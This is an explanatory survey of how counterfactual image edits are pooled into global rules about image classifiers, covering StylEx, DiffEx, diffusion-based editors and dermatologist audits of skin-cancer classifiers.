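# Pooling counterfactual image edits into global rules about an image classifier

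## From one edited image to a general claim

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "smiling", "bedroom" or "cannot turn right". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about why a picture received its label. One alternative is a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited copy of the picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. If closing the lips in a portrait turns "smiling" into "not smiling", the mouth mattered to that decision.

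A counterfactual edit concerns only one image. Several research groups have tried pooling, which means drawing a general statement about a classifier from many such edits, for example that vehicles in the left lane lead to the label "cannot turn right". The target classifier is the classifier under study, and a flip is a change in its label caused by an edit.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

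Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without needing to understand the program. Ideally the counterfactual changes as little as possible, so that it describes what philosophers call the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different.

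Finding it is an optimisation problem. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier's output and y′ for the output wanted instead. Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the flip term, which shrinks as the output approaches the target y′. The function d measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original, and penalizing this distance keeps the change small. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the search starts with some λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which gives several counterfactuals for one decision.

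The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search gave one strong student a grade-point average of minus 1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic drop in grades counted as a small change. When they divided each difference by the spread of its variable and searched again with the same network, the student kept an average of 3.5 and lost about fifteen points on the exam instead.

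### Why images need a generator

A photograph is also a list of numbers, a few for each pixel, so the same search works on an image classifier. The result is usually useless as an explanation, because the search tends to flip the label by adding a faint pattern, spread over much of the picture, that no human can see. Machine learning researchers already knew such pictures as adversarial examples, and Wachter and colleagues conceded that the two are essentially the same. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, wrote both as one constrained problem: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a label other than the original. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods coincide, and bounds on how far their solutions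 can differ.

The loan example informs people, while the doctored photograph baffles them. Wachter and colleagues blamed unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to very many values, and the fact that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both explanations. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel flipped the label of most test images. That change is sparse and visible, but it still explains nothing. Adversarial pictures are also not confined to the computer, since some keep their effect after someone prints them and photographs the print with a poor camera. Browne and Swift argue that the two cases differ in whether the changed values mean anything to people. An applicant knows what income is, but the brightness of one pixel corresponds to nothing a person has a word for.

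*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) finds that the two differ formally in how they relate to the true label and in how strictly they must stay near the original. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual does not. If an edit adds a smile to a portrait and the classifier correctly answers "smiling", the edit is still a good counterfactual.

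Browne and Swift's diagnosis is the one that matters for pooling, because a general claim needs changes that can be given the same name in many pictures, and pixel noise can't be described that way. Most methods therefore confine the search to realistic pictures by using a generator, an image model that has learned what photographs of a certain kind look like. But the invisible patterns do affect the target classifier, and these methods will miss them.

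### How the generators make edits

Older methods often use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained together. One turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and the other learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, slightly changing the code yields another plausible picture, perhaps with longer hair or a different expression. A counterfactual method finds a code that reproduces the photograph, then shifts the code until the classifier's label changes, with a penalty on the size of the shift. Details that the GAN cannot reproduce are lost before the editing starts. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures into codes and reconstruct them, allow the same procedure.

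Diffusion models learn to predict the random noise added to photographs in varying amounts, so that they can turn a noisy picture into a clean one in many small steps. To edit a photograph, a method adds noise to it and then removes the noise, nudging every step towards the other label. The nudge comes from the target classifier's gradient, which indicates how each pixel would have to change to make that label more probable. But target classifiers are normally trained on clean pictures and give poor gradients on noisy ones. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME. To avoid this problem, DiME runs the denoising to the end at every step, runs the classifier on the clean result and carries the gradient back to the noisy picture. With sixty steps to go, then fifty-nine, and so on, this adds up to roughly the 1,800 steps per counterfactual that *Concept-based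 Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes to DiME.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach, replacing the inner run with a one-step estimate of the clean picture. The loss that guides the edit has a flip term, which rewards the new label, and two closeness terms, one penalising changes in structure and appearance and the other penalising pixel-by-pixel differences. The method also tries increasing weights on the flip term, much as Wachter and colleagues raise λ. Its new feature is a pair of masks, recomputed at each step, that confine the edit to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. For adding or removing a smile, the wider mask starts from the top 5 per cent of pixels. Earlier methods often altered the whole face slightly, so a viewer had to guess which changes mattered.

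Speed matters more for pooling many edits than for explaining a single image. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly refine the image at a single noise level until the probability of the new label reaches a set threshold. They report producing 1,000 edited faces in a little over six minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME.

A realistic generator does not prevent adversarial patterns by itself, so *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to correct the target classifier's gradient. This improves the images, but the edits now reflect both classifiers, so any conclusion about the target alone must account for the second one's influence.

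Images can also be edited without a generator. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take a real picture that already has the other label and look for a region that pushes the classifier towards that label when pasted into the original. Every pixel then comes from a photograph, though the composite may look unrealistic.

### From local to global

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a global explanation as one that aims to capture the model's behaviour across the entire input space. The two can give very different pictures of a model. In the law-school network, counterfactuals for Black students changed their race but those for white students did not, so someone who looked only at white students would have found no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues concluded that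 a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that race affected that person's result, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Pooling tries to make individual explanations usable in that kind of analysis.

Single edits are also ambiguous. Suppose an edit that flips the classifier's output from "young" to "old" adds wrinkles, thins the hair and adds glasses. We can't tell from that one pair of images which of the three changes caused the flip. If wrinkles appear in all of two hundred such pairs and glasses in only thirty, we have some evidence that wrinkles matter more to the classifier.

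The systems that pool counterfactuals differ a great deal in their machinery, but the same five steps keep turning up:

1. Choose the images: which ones, how many, and with which starting labels.
2. Edit each of them until the label flips.
3. Name what changed, for instance "a van appeared in the left lane".
4. Pool the changes that recur into a hypothesis, a general statement that nobody has tested yet.
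5. Test it, by making the named change on purpose in other images and counting how often the label follows.

People can do the naming and pooling by eye, or software can do them. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for both. Other global explanations start from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction, or from concept vectors, which represent human ideas in the classifier's activations.

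### What a global rule looks like

A global rule is a statement, meant to hold across many images, about which visual features lead to which label. The simplest form is a list of attributes ranked by how much each one changes the classifier's output. Such a list gives the size of each effect but usually doesn't cover combinations of attributes. Another form is a direction in a generator's latent space, a shift that produces roughly the same visual change when added to the code of any image. A direction is exact and easy to apply, but a person still has to look at the results and decide what to call it. Sentences are the easiest form to read but the least precise. For example, "A car in the left lane can lead to 'cannot turn right'" doesn't specify how often this happens.

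Logical formulas are stricter. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, turn neurons in a network's last layer into logical predicates, tie these to visual concepts and write rules for each class. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use images in which people have marked the objects. They blur everything except a few objects and look for the smallest sets that preserve at least 95 per cent of the classifier's score for the class. To pool the results, they pick the set that explains the most images, remove those images and repeat. Their formula for "Bedroom" begins with bed (26 per cent of images), or wall and bed (25 per cent), or wall and background (7 per cent). The formula includes "wall and bed", although "bed" makes it logically redundant, because the bed alone did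 not keep the score high enough for a quarter of the bedrooms.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage and precision measure how good a rule is. Coverage is the share of images that a rule, or a set of rules, accounts for. Precision is the share of correct predictions among the images the rule applies to, where a prediction is correct if it matches the target classifier's output, even if that output is wrong.

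In a hypothetical set of ten street photographs, the target classifier labels six "cannot turn right" and four "can turn right". Five of the ten have a vehicle in the left lane, and the classifier labels four of those "cannot turn right". Four other photographs have a wet road, and two of those get the same label.

| Rule for "cannot turn right" | Applies to | Correct on | Precision | Coverage of the six |
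|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the left lane | 5 | 4 | 80% | 67% |
| Vehicle in the left lane, or wet road | 9 | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Any photograph at all | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

Adding the wet road raises coverage to 100 per cent but leaves a rule hardly more precise than calling every photograph "cannot turn right". Coverage figures also need a stated denominator, because the left-lane rule accounts for four of the six photographs with that label but applies to five of all ten. Some researchers also use "coverage" to mean the share of the features the classifier responds to that a rule mentions. If the classifier responds to left-lane vehicles, red lights and wet roads, a rule that mentions only the vehicles covers one feature in three. This share can be calculated only in experiments with a classifier built to follow a known rule, because otherwise nobody has the full list of features.

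Vasu and colleagues' results show the same tension on real data. Their formulas cover 100 per cent of the images they were built from, by construction, while coverage of held-back images levels off at about 85 per cent with twenty clauses for the two scene classes they plot. But the "Bedroom" formula also contains the bare clause "wall", which fits plenty of dining rooms, and they acknowledge that one clause may cover images of different classes. They therefore built a second kind of explanation, an ordered list in which each clause points to one class and the clauses with the fewest wrong images come first. For a vision transformer, a common type of neural network, this list reproduced 76 per cent of the classifier's decisions on scenes and 53 per cent on a dataset of object parts. They convert the 76 per cent into "about 85%" of the model's behaviour by allowing for the model's own accuracy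 of roughly 90 per cent, but 76 per cent is the figure to use because they scored the list against the classifier's decisions, not the true labels.

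## StylEx: ranking attributes by their effect across a dataset

If a generator can change one visual attribute at a time, researchers can pool its edits largely by averaging. They make the same edit in many images, and the average change in the classifier's output measures how much the attribute matters. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Explaining in Style* to build StylEx, an early system that ranks attributes by their effect across a dataset. For a classifier that sorts faces into "young" and "old", the ranking includes skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour.

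### Training the generator around the classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic pictures. Each layer of its generator converts the latent code into a list of numbers that control how that layer draws the picture. Together these lists make up the style vector, and each number in it is a style coordinate. Earlier research had found that many style coordinates each control a single visible property, so changing one might open a cat's mouth and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

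An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns only to imitate photographs and may leave out details that matter to a particular classifier. When Lang and colleagues trained one on retinal photographs without involving the classifier, all the generated pictures fell into the class "healthy", so shifting a coordinate could not have shown a sign of disease.

StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a code, the system appends the classifier's output C(x) to it, and the generator draws a reconstruction x̂ from the two. The encoder, the generator and the GAN's second network, the discriminator, learn together while the classifier stays fixed. The training loss has four terms:

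L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls, where L_cls = KL(C(x̂) ‖ C(x))

L_adv rewards pictures that pass for real photographs, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. L_rec penalises differences between the photograph and its reconstruction, measured in pixels, in perceptual similarity and in their codes. The new term, L_cls, is the KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the two pictures. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they move apart, so the generator has to preserve whatever the classifier used. The term doesn't require the preserved detail to be visible, so in principle a generator could satisfy it partly with faint patterns like those in adversarial examples.

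### How AttFind searches the coordinates

The trained generator has far too many style coordinates for anyone to inspect by hand. A search procedure called AttFind picks out the ones that move the classifier. It runs once for each label y:

1. Take a set of images to which the classifier gives some label other than y.
2. In each image, shift each style coordinate up by a fixed amount and then down by the same amount. Record how much the classifier's score for y changes each time.
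3. Average the changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction. Discard a coordinate if both directions raise the average.
4. Put the coordinate and direction with the largest average on the list.
5. Remove every image whose score rose by more than a threshold t under that change. These images count as explained.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates. Stop when no images are left or when the list has reached a chosen length M.

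The score is the logit, the raw number that the classifier produces before converting it to a probability. Lang and colleagues say the search ends when either stopping condition holds, but their printed pseudocode ends it only when both hold. An image can count as explained even if its label hasn't flipped, because the threshold applies only to the rise in the score.

### A worked example

In this example, a classifier labels four portraits, A to D, "young", and y is "old". The label flips when the score for "old" rises above zero. A, B and C start at −1, close to the boundary, and D starts at −4. The table gives invented score changes for five coordinates, each in its better direction. The coordinates are named for readability, but AttFind identifies them only by number.

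| Coordinate | A | B | C | D | Average | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilt | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +3.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Greyer hair | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Thinner eyebrows | +0.2 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Glasses | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Moustache | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose that tilting the head the other way also raises the score, by about 0.3 in each portrait, while the other four coordinates lower it when reversed. AttFind then discards head tilt, even though it has the largest average effect, and selects greyer hair first. With t = 1, greyer hair explains only portrait D, so AttFind removes D from the set.

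The averages over A, B and C are 1.2 for glasses, 0.83 for eyebrows and 0.8 for the moustache. Glasses therefore rank second, and since they raise all three scores by more than 1, no images remain and the search stops. The final list is greyer hair, then glasses. Eyebrows have a higher average than glasses over all four portraits, but they are not on the list because D, where they had their largest effect, was removed after hair was selected. If t had been 5, no image would have been removed and the attributes would have been ranked by their averages over all four portraits: hair, eyebrows, glasses, moustache.

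Counting flips gives another order. Glasses have three, hair and eyebrows have one each, and the moustache has none. Greyer hair has a high average because of a single portrait, a weakness of any mean over few images. But flip counts depend heavily on where the images start. If A, B and C had started at −0.6 instead of −1, the moustache would have flipped all three and tied with glasses, with no change in how the classifier responds to moustaches. Average effect better measures how strongly the classifier responds to an attribute, while flip counts better measure how often the attribute decides the label in a particular set of photographs.

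### How many images the top attributes flip

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on seven classifiers, each at least 95 per cent accurate. Two judged the apparent age and gender of faces. The other five distinguished cats from dogs, healthy leaves from sick ones, retinas with a form of diabetic swelling from those without it, species of wild cat, and 200 species of bird. For six of the seven classifiers, they took 1,000 random images and counted how many classifications they could flip by changing up to ten of the top attributes.

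The StylEx paper compares its method with two alternatives. One ran AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. The other used a selection method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which looks for the coordinates whose values differ most between the labels, without testing how edits change the classifier's output.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' selection |
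|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apparent age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Apparent gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the gain comes from testing edits on the classifier, and training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. Joint training matters when the classifier's decision depends on small details, as with leaves and retinas. Cats and dogs look so different that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision, and it took forty to flip it for 94 per cent of the images.

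These percentages measure the share of images whose label flips when the listed attributes are used together, not the effect of each attribute. A flip that needs six changes at once doesn't show that any one of the six would decide a label alone. A list can also flip nearly every image while omitting other features the classifier uses.

The dataset-wide list can also differ from the explanation of a single face. *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022), an independent replication, found that the five strongest attributes for one portrait were glasses, white hair, a covered neck, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness, both prominent in the overall ranking, were not among them.

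### Whether people can recognise and name the attributes

AttFind returns numbered coordinates, so a person has to infer what each one means from how it changes the image. Videos on the supplementary page of *Explaining in Style* show a knob for each attribute, and the face and the classifier's probability change as the knob moves. In medicine, where researchers have since used StylEx to audit classifiers, a specialist has to interpret the attributes.

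Lang and colleagues ran two user studies to see whether laypeople could recognise the attributes. In one, participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing in different images, then picked which of two further animations showed that attribute again. Guessing would be right half the time. With the top six coordinates from StylEx, participants were right 98 per cent of the time for perceived age, 96 for gender, 93 for cats and dogs and 92 for leaves. With the coordinates selected by Wu and colleagues' method, the figures were 85, 78, 65 and 91 per cent.

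Recognising a change is easier than naming it, so a second group described each attribute in one to four words. For one leading coordinate of the age classifier, everyone wrote "glasses". For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, at least one word appeared in every description.

When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the studies with 30 people each, recognition was almost as good, at 98 per cent for age and 94 per cent for gender. Participants agreed less on what to call the attributes. Among seven attributes of faces, 93 per cent of participants used "mustache" for one and 90 per cent used "eyebrow" for another. But the most common word for a third was "tooth", used by 30 per cent, and for a fourth it was "bright", used by 37 per cent, while 30 per cent used "skin". Fewer than half the participants agreed on a name for either of these last two attributes, so any written rule about them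 would depend on who wrote it.

In the same replication, Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the system from the one trained model that Lang and colleagues had released, and found the same four leading attributes for age. They could not check whether training with the classifier helps, because the training code was unavailable and the original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors. They trained a small version on handwritten digits, but their classifier gave every digit the same label, so the generator could learn nothing from it. A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained its own models at lower resolution on three datasets. Its 54 participants could identify the attributes "to a certain degree", and its results broadly supported the original claims, though the poorer image quality prevented a direct comparison.

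### Starting from a vocabulary

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, reversed the order of naming and editing. Their system, DiffEx, starts with a list of words and measures how the classifier's score changes when an image editor applies each one. To build the list, they gave GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, a few pictures from a domain and asked it for every feature that might matter in that domain. The answers form a hierarchy. For birds, "beak" branches into beak colour, shape and size, and beak colour branches into colours such as yellow, black and orange.

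A text-guided editor based on Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose diffusion model, then makes each change in N sample images. In the preprint, the influence of a term s is the average size of the change in the classifier's score f:

I(s) = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)|

In the published version, Kazimi and colleagues take the averages first and then the size of their difference:

I(s) = |(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ′) − (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)|

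The two formulas can give very different results. If a fringe raises the score for "young" by 2 on half the faces and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the first formula gives an influence of 2 and the second gives 0. The first is better at detecting that the classifier responds to fringes at all, but the second is closer to what a global rule requires, which is an effect in a consistent direction. Neither formula records whether the attribute raises or lowers the score.

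Testing every term and combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a version of beam search. It scores the broad groups first and keeps the best few that pass a threshold. It then adds more specific terms to each and keeps a combination only if it scores higher than its parent. This saves many image edits, but the search never tests a decisive detail inside a discarded group. It can also find pairs of attributes that have a large effect only together. In one example, changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely moved the classifier's age score, but changing both shifted it strongly towards "young".

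### What is gained and lost when names come first

The most obvious advantage of DiffEx is that every result already has a name. It also needs no training for each new classifier. Its general-purpose diffusion model can draw whole scenes, so it works on images that a GAN trained on faces or leaves could not handle. Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a tractor or a dirt road pushed a classifier from "urban" towards "rural", and that adding a collar made an animal more likely to be labelled a dog. They suspect that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs.

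In the preprint, Kazimi and colleagues tested one such finding by adding 100 edited faces with a fringe to an age classifier's training images and retraining it. Its accuracy on people with a fringe rose from 68 to 96 per cent, which is good evidence that fringes had been causing errors.

The main drawback is that the search can find only features in the vocabulary. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss important ones, especially in specialised fields. StylEx doesn't use a predefined vocabulary, so it can find an effect that nobody thought to name, provided that some coordinate controls it.

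A word may also describe the edit poorly. DiffEx measures the effect of everything the editor changes when prompted with "grey hair", which may include adding a few wrinkles. When 50 participants rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.2 for both birds and faces, barely above the midpoint. Kazimi and colleagues consider these ratings a success, but if an edit regularly changes something else, its score can't be credited to the named attribute alone.

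Some terms are closer to diagnoses than to visual features. "Glaucoma" ranks first for a classifier of retinal disease, and "leaf disease" scores 0.77 for a classifier of sick and healthy leaves. The leaf classifier's response to disease is reassuring, but it doesn't show which colour or texture the classifier relies on.

Kazimi and colleagues also credit DiffEx with finding more attributes than StylEx, ten against four for retinas, but they count an attribute as missing from StylEx if it was not mentioned by Lang and colleagues, who reported only their top attributes. Several of the added attributes barely change the classifier's output, such as cataract, which scores 0.04 on retinas, and leaf orientation, which scores 0.03 on leaves. In another comparison, 35 people chose which attribute of a bird had changed, and were right 88 per cent of the time with DiffEx, 77 per cent with StylEx and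 53 per cent with Grad-CAM, a method that overlays a heat map on the picture. The DiffEx group saw the attribute's name next to the image and the StylEx group did not, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which system explains better.

### Naming the parts that change

In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) combine a fixed vocabulary with edits that need no generator. Like Goyal and colleagues, they swap in regions from other photographs. They make the swaps in the classifier's internal feature map, a 7 by 7 grid, rather than in the pixels.

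The earlier method often replaced a wing with a head, a change with no sensible description. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore added a term that favours swaps between matching parts, and let the search draw on several photographs of the other species. With one common classifier of bird species, the average number of swaps needed to flip the prediction fell from 5.5 to 3.9, and the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8 to 35 per cent, which was still a minority.

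To name a swap, they first detect which part of the bird the cell shows. They then calculate how much each attribute of that part, such as a hooked or an orange beak, contributes to the classifier's score before and after the swap, and report the one whose contribution grew most. The vocabulary has 77 such attributes, taken from people's annotations of the photographs. The reported attribute distinguished the two species in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 67.0 per cent for Goyal and colleagues' swaps and 46.7 per cent for SCOUT, a method based on heat maps. This test measures whether the attribute differs between the species, not whether the classifier uses it, so an answer about beaks can count as correct even if the classifier distinguishes the species by the branch they sit on.

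Each swap yields one attribute for one pair of photographs, and counting the attributes over many pairs would give a ranking like those of StylEx and DiffEx. In a separate experiment, Vandenhende and colleagues had people do the pooling. Participants first saw ten photographs of two unfamiliar species and could not tell which was which. They then studied ten swaps made from other photographs, with everything outside the swapped regions blurred, and sorted the original ten. They were right 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for people who had studied Goyal and colleagues' swaps. People can evidently learn a usable rule from ten edits, although the test measured how well they recognised the birds rather than how well they could predict the classifier's output.

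## Medical audits: experts reading many counterfactuals

People have to name the coordinates StylEx finds, and laypeople disagreed about some of the names even for faces. Naming is harder for retinas and skin lesions, because most people lack the words for what they see. Two research groups therefore asked medical specialists to look at the edits. In one study, two dermatologists independently annotated hundreds of image pairs, and the researchers counted their notes. In the other, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists watched a few examples of each attribute and discussed what might explain it.

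### Image pairs for five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection run in smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, ModelDerm is an earlier version of a product approved for use in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The preprint appeared in May 2023, and the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared that December. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), later revised some of the preprint's claims.

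DeGrave and colleagues made the edits by adapting an older method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a GAN for one classifier. The generator receives a photograph and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and must produce a realistic picture that scores close to the middle of that range. When it edits this picture back towards the original score, it should also recover roughly the original photograph, which discourages unnecessary changes. They started with a weight of 100 on this last requirement and lowered it to 3, by which point they could see the edits. The size of the edits therefore depended partly on what people could notice.

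DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator. In the older method, it compares each edited picture with real pictures that received the target score, so the generator learns to copy anything those pictures have in common, even if the classifier ignores it. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier on images without dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The older method altered the dot along with the lesion, so a pooled count of its edits would have wrongly listed the dot among the features the classifier uses. Their version, which compares edits with real pictures of any score, left the dot alone.

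They trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection holds 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin, and the other holds 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The generator made two edited versions of each original image, one the classifier classified as benign and one it classified as malignant. Readers compared the two versions with each other, so any tint or blur the generator adds to all its images would appear in both and not count as a difference.

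Two dermatologists then screened the edits and rejected any with visible artefacts. An original image stayed in the study only if its edits passed for all five classifiers. Ninety-two clinical photographs met this standard, and the researchers included 100 dermoscopic images to keep the numbers similar. The 192 images and five classifiers gave 960 pairs.

### From notes to percentages

The readers were two board-certified dermatologists who each had six years of experience and had co-written the study. They saw each pair in random order and did not know which classifier it came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. First they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma. Then they typed every difference they noticed and marked its direction, from "A only" to "B only".

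After each reader had annotated 100 pairs, the group merged the free-text notes into a standard list, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the readers could choose from this list or add new terms.

The tally is a simple average. Let s(e, c, a, d, i) equal 1 if reader e noted that attribute a differed in direction d between the two edits of image i for classifier c, and 0 otherwise. With E readers and I images, the score is

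S(c, a, d) = (1 / (E · I)) Σₑ Σᵢ s(e, c, a, d, i)

An attribute counts as malignant for a classifier if its score in the malignant direction is more than twice its score in the benign direction, and as benign if the reverse is true. Otherwise it has no predominant direction.

Suppose both readers look at 100 pairs for one classifier. The first notes more hair in the benign image 30 times and in the malignant image 5 times, while the second notes it 12 and 7 times. The benign score is 42 out of 200, or 21 per cent, and the malignant score is 12 out of 200, or 6 per cent. Hair therefore counts as a benign sign for this classifier. With the second reader's notes alone, hair would have had no predominant direction, because 12 is less than twice 7.

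### What the readers found

The dermatologists most often noted a difference in how dark the lesion was, and they noted it in most pairs for every classifier. The darker version was usually the one classified as malignant, and dermatologists also associate darker lesions with malignancy. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were missing from its training data. The version with more colours was also usually the malignant one. For SIIM-ISIC in particular, the malignant version often had a bluish-white veil, which dermatologists regard as a specific sign of melanoma.

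Other differences lay outside the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin tended to go with "benign" in dermoscopic images, but sometimes went with "malignant" in clinical photographs. Brown spots on the surrounding skin and a pinker background each pointed towards malignancy for some classifiers and away from it for others. The readers noted the pinker background in up to 42 per cent of the pairs for a single classifier. The pink often covered the whole picture evenly, as it would under different lighting or camera settings. An app that reacts to such a tint could give a different answer about the same mole photographed under another lamp.

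These results are useful because they are specific to each classifier. A statement like "skin-cancer classifiers treat brown spots as malignant" would be wrong for some of the five, even though they all do the same task.

### How far two readers agreed

DeGrave found that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The claim that darker lesions push Scanoma towards "malignant" is therefore safer than any exact percentage given for it. DeGrave advises against making fine comparisons between the percentages.

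The study also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier on which image was more suspicious. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. These figures do not measure how well the two dermatologists agreed with each other. ModelDerm's kappa was negative on dermoscopic images, which means it picked the same image as the dermatologists less often than expected by chance. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so a classifier whose edits make sense to a doctor is not necessarily more accurate.

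### Testing one claim without the generator

To confirm that a change the experts noted affects the classifier by itself, researchers need to make that change alone. DeGrave and colleagues point out that existing tools cannot do this reliably for most attributes. Nobody can add an irregular pigment network to a photograph, for example, and be sure that nothing else has changed. Colour is an exception, because a formula can shift it throughout an image.

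They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's output changed. The outputs moved in the directions the readers had noted. For instance, pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma. This is good evidence, because the test used many more images than the readers had seen and did not involve the generator. But the test covers only one of the ten leading attributes for dermoscopic images.

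The test also shows that how often readers note an attribute is a poor measure of its effect. They noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's output the most, lowering it by 0.17. An attribute's frequency in the notes depends on how strongly the classifier responds to it, but also on how many images it is relevant to, how readily the generator produces it and how easily a reader spots it.

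A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference, and it consistently went with "malignant". The preprint suggested this might help explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin, but noted that the edits could not separate skin tone from lighting. When the researchers later changed image brightness directly, the results varied considerably with the method. DeGrave's thesis therefore treats a link to skin tone as a possibility that needs further study.

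They also checked the generators by retraining some from scratch. The new versions changed the same key attributes as the old ones, so those attributes were probably not accidents of a single training run.

### From classifier to panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, hoped to learn about disease as well as about classifiers. Some classifiers can predict things from medical images that doctors cannot, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and whatever they respond to might be new to medicine. Lang, who also led the original work on StylEx, applied it with a new group of colleagues to eight prediction tasks in photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. The procedure has four stages:

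1. Train a classifier and measure its accuracy on images it has not seen.
2. Train a StylEx generator on the same images, guided by the classifier.
3. Shift each style coordinate up and down in 1,000 images, and keep those that often change the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15.
4. Show the remaining attributes to a panel, which proposes explanations and ways to test them.

The first stage matters because a classifier that predicts poorly may have learned little about the condition. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Four of the eight classifiers fell short, including those for smoking and high blood sugar, which reached only about 0.7. An attribute can still accurately describe how such a classifier behaves, but it is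 weaker evidence about the disease.

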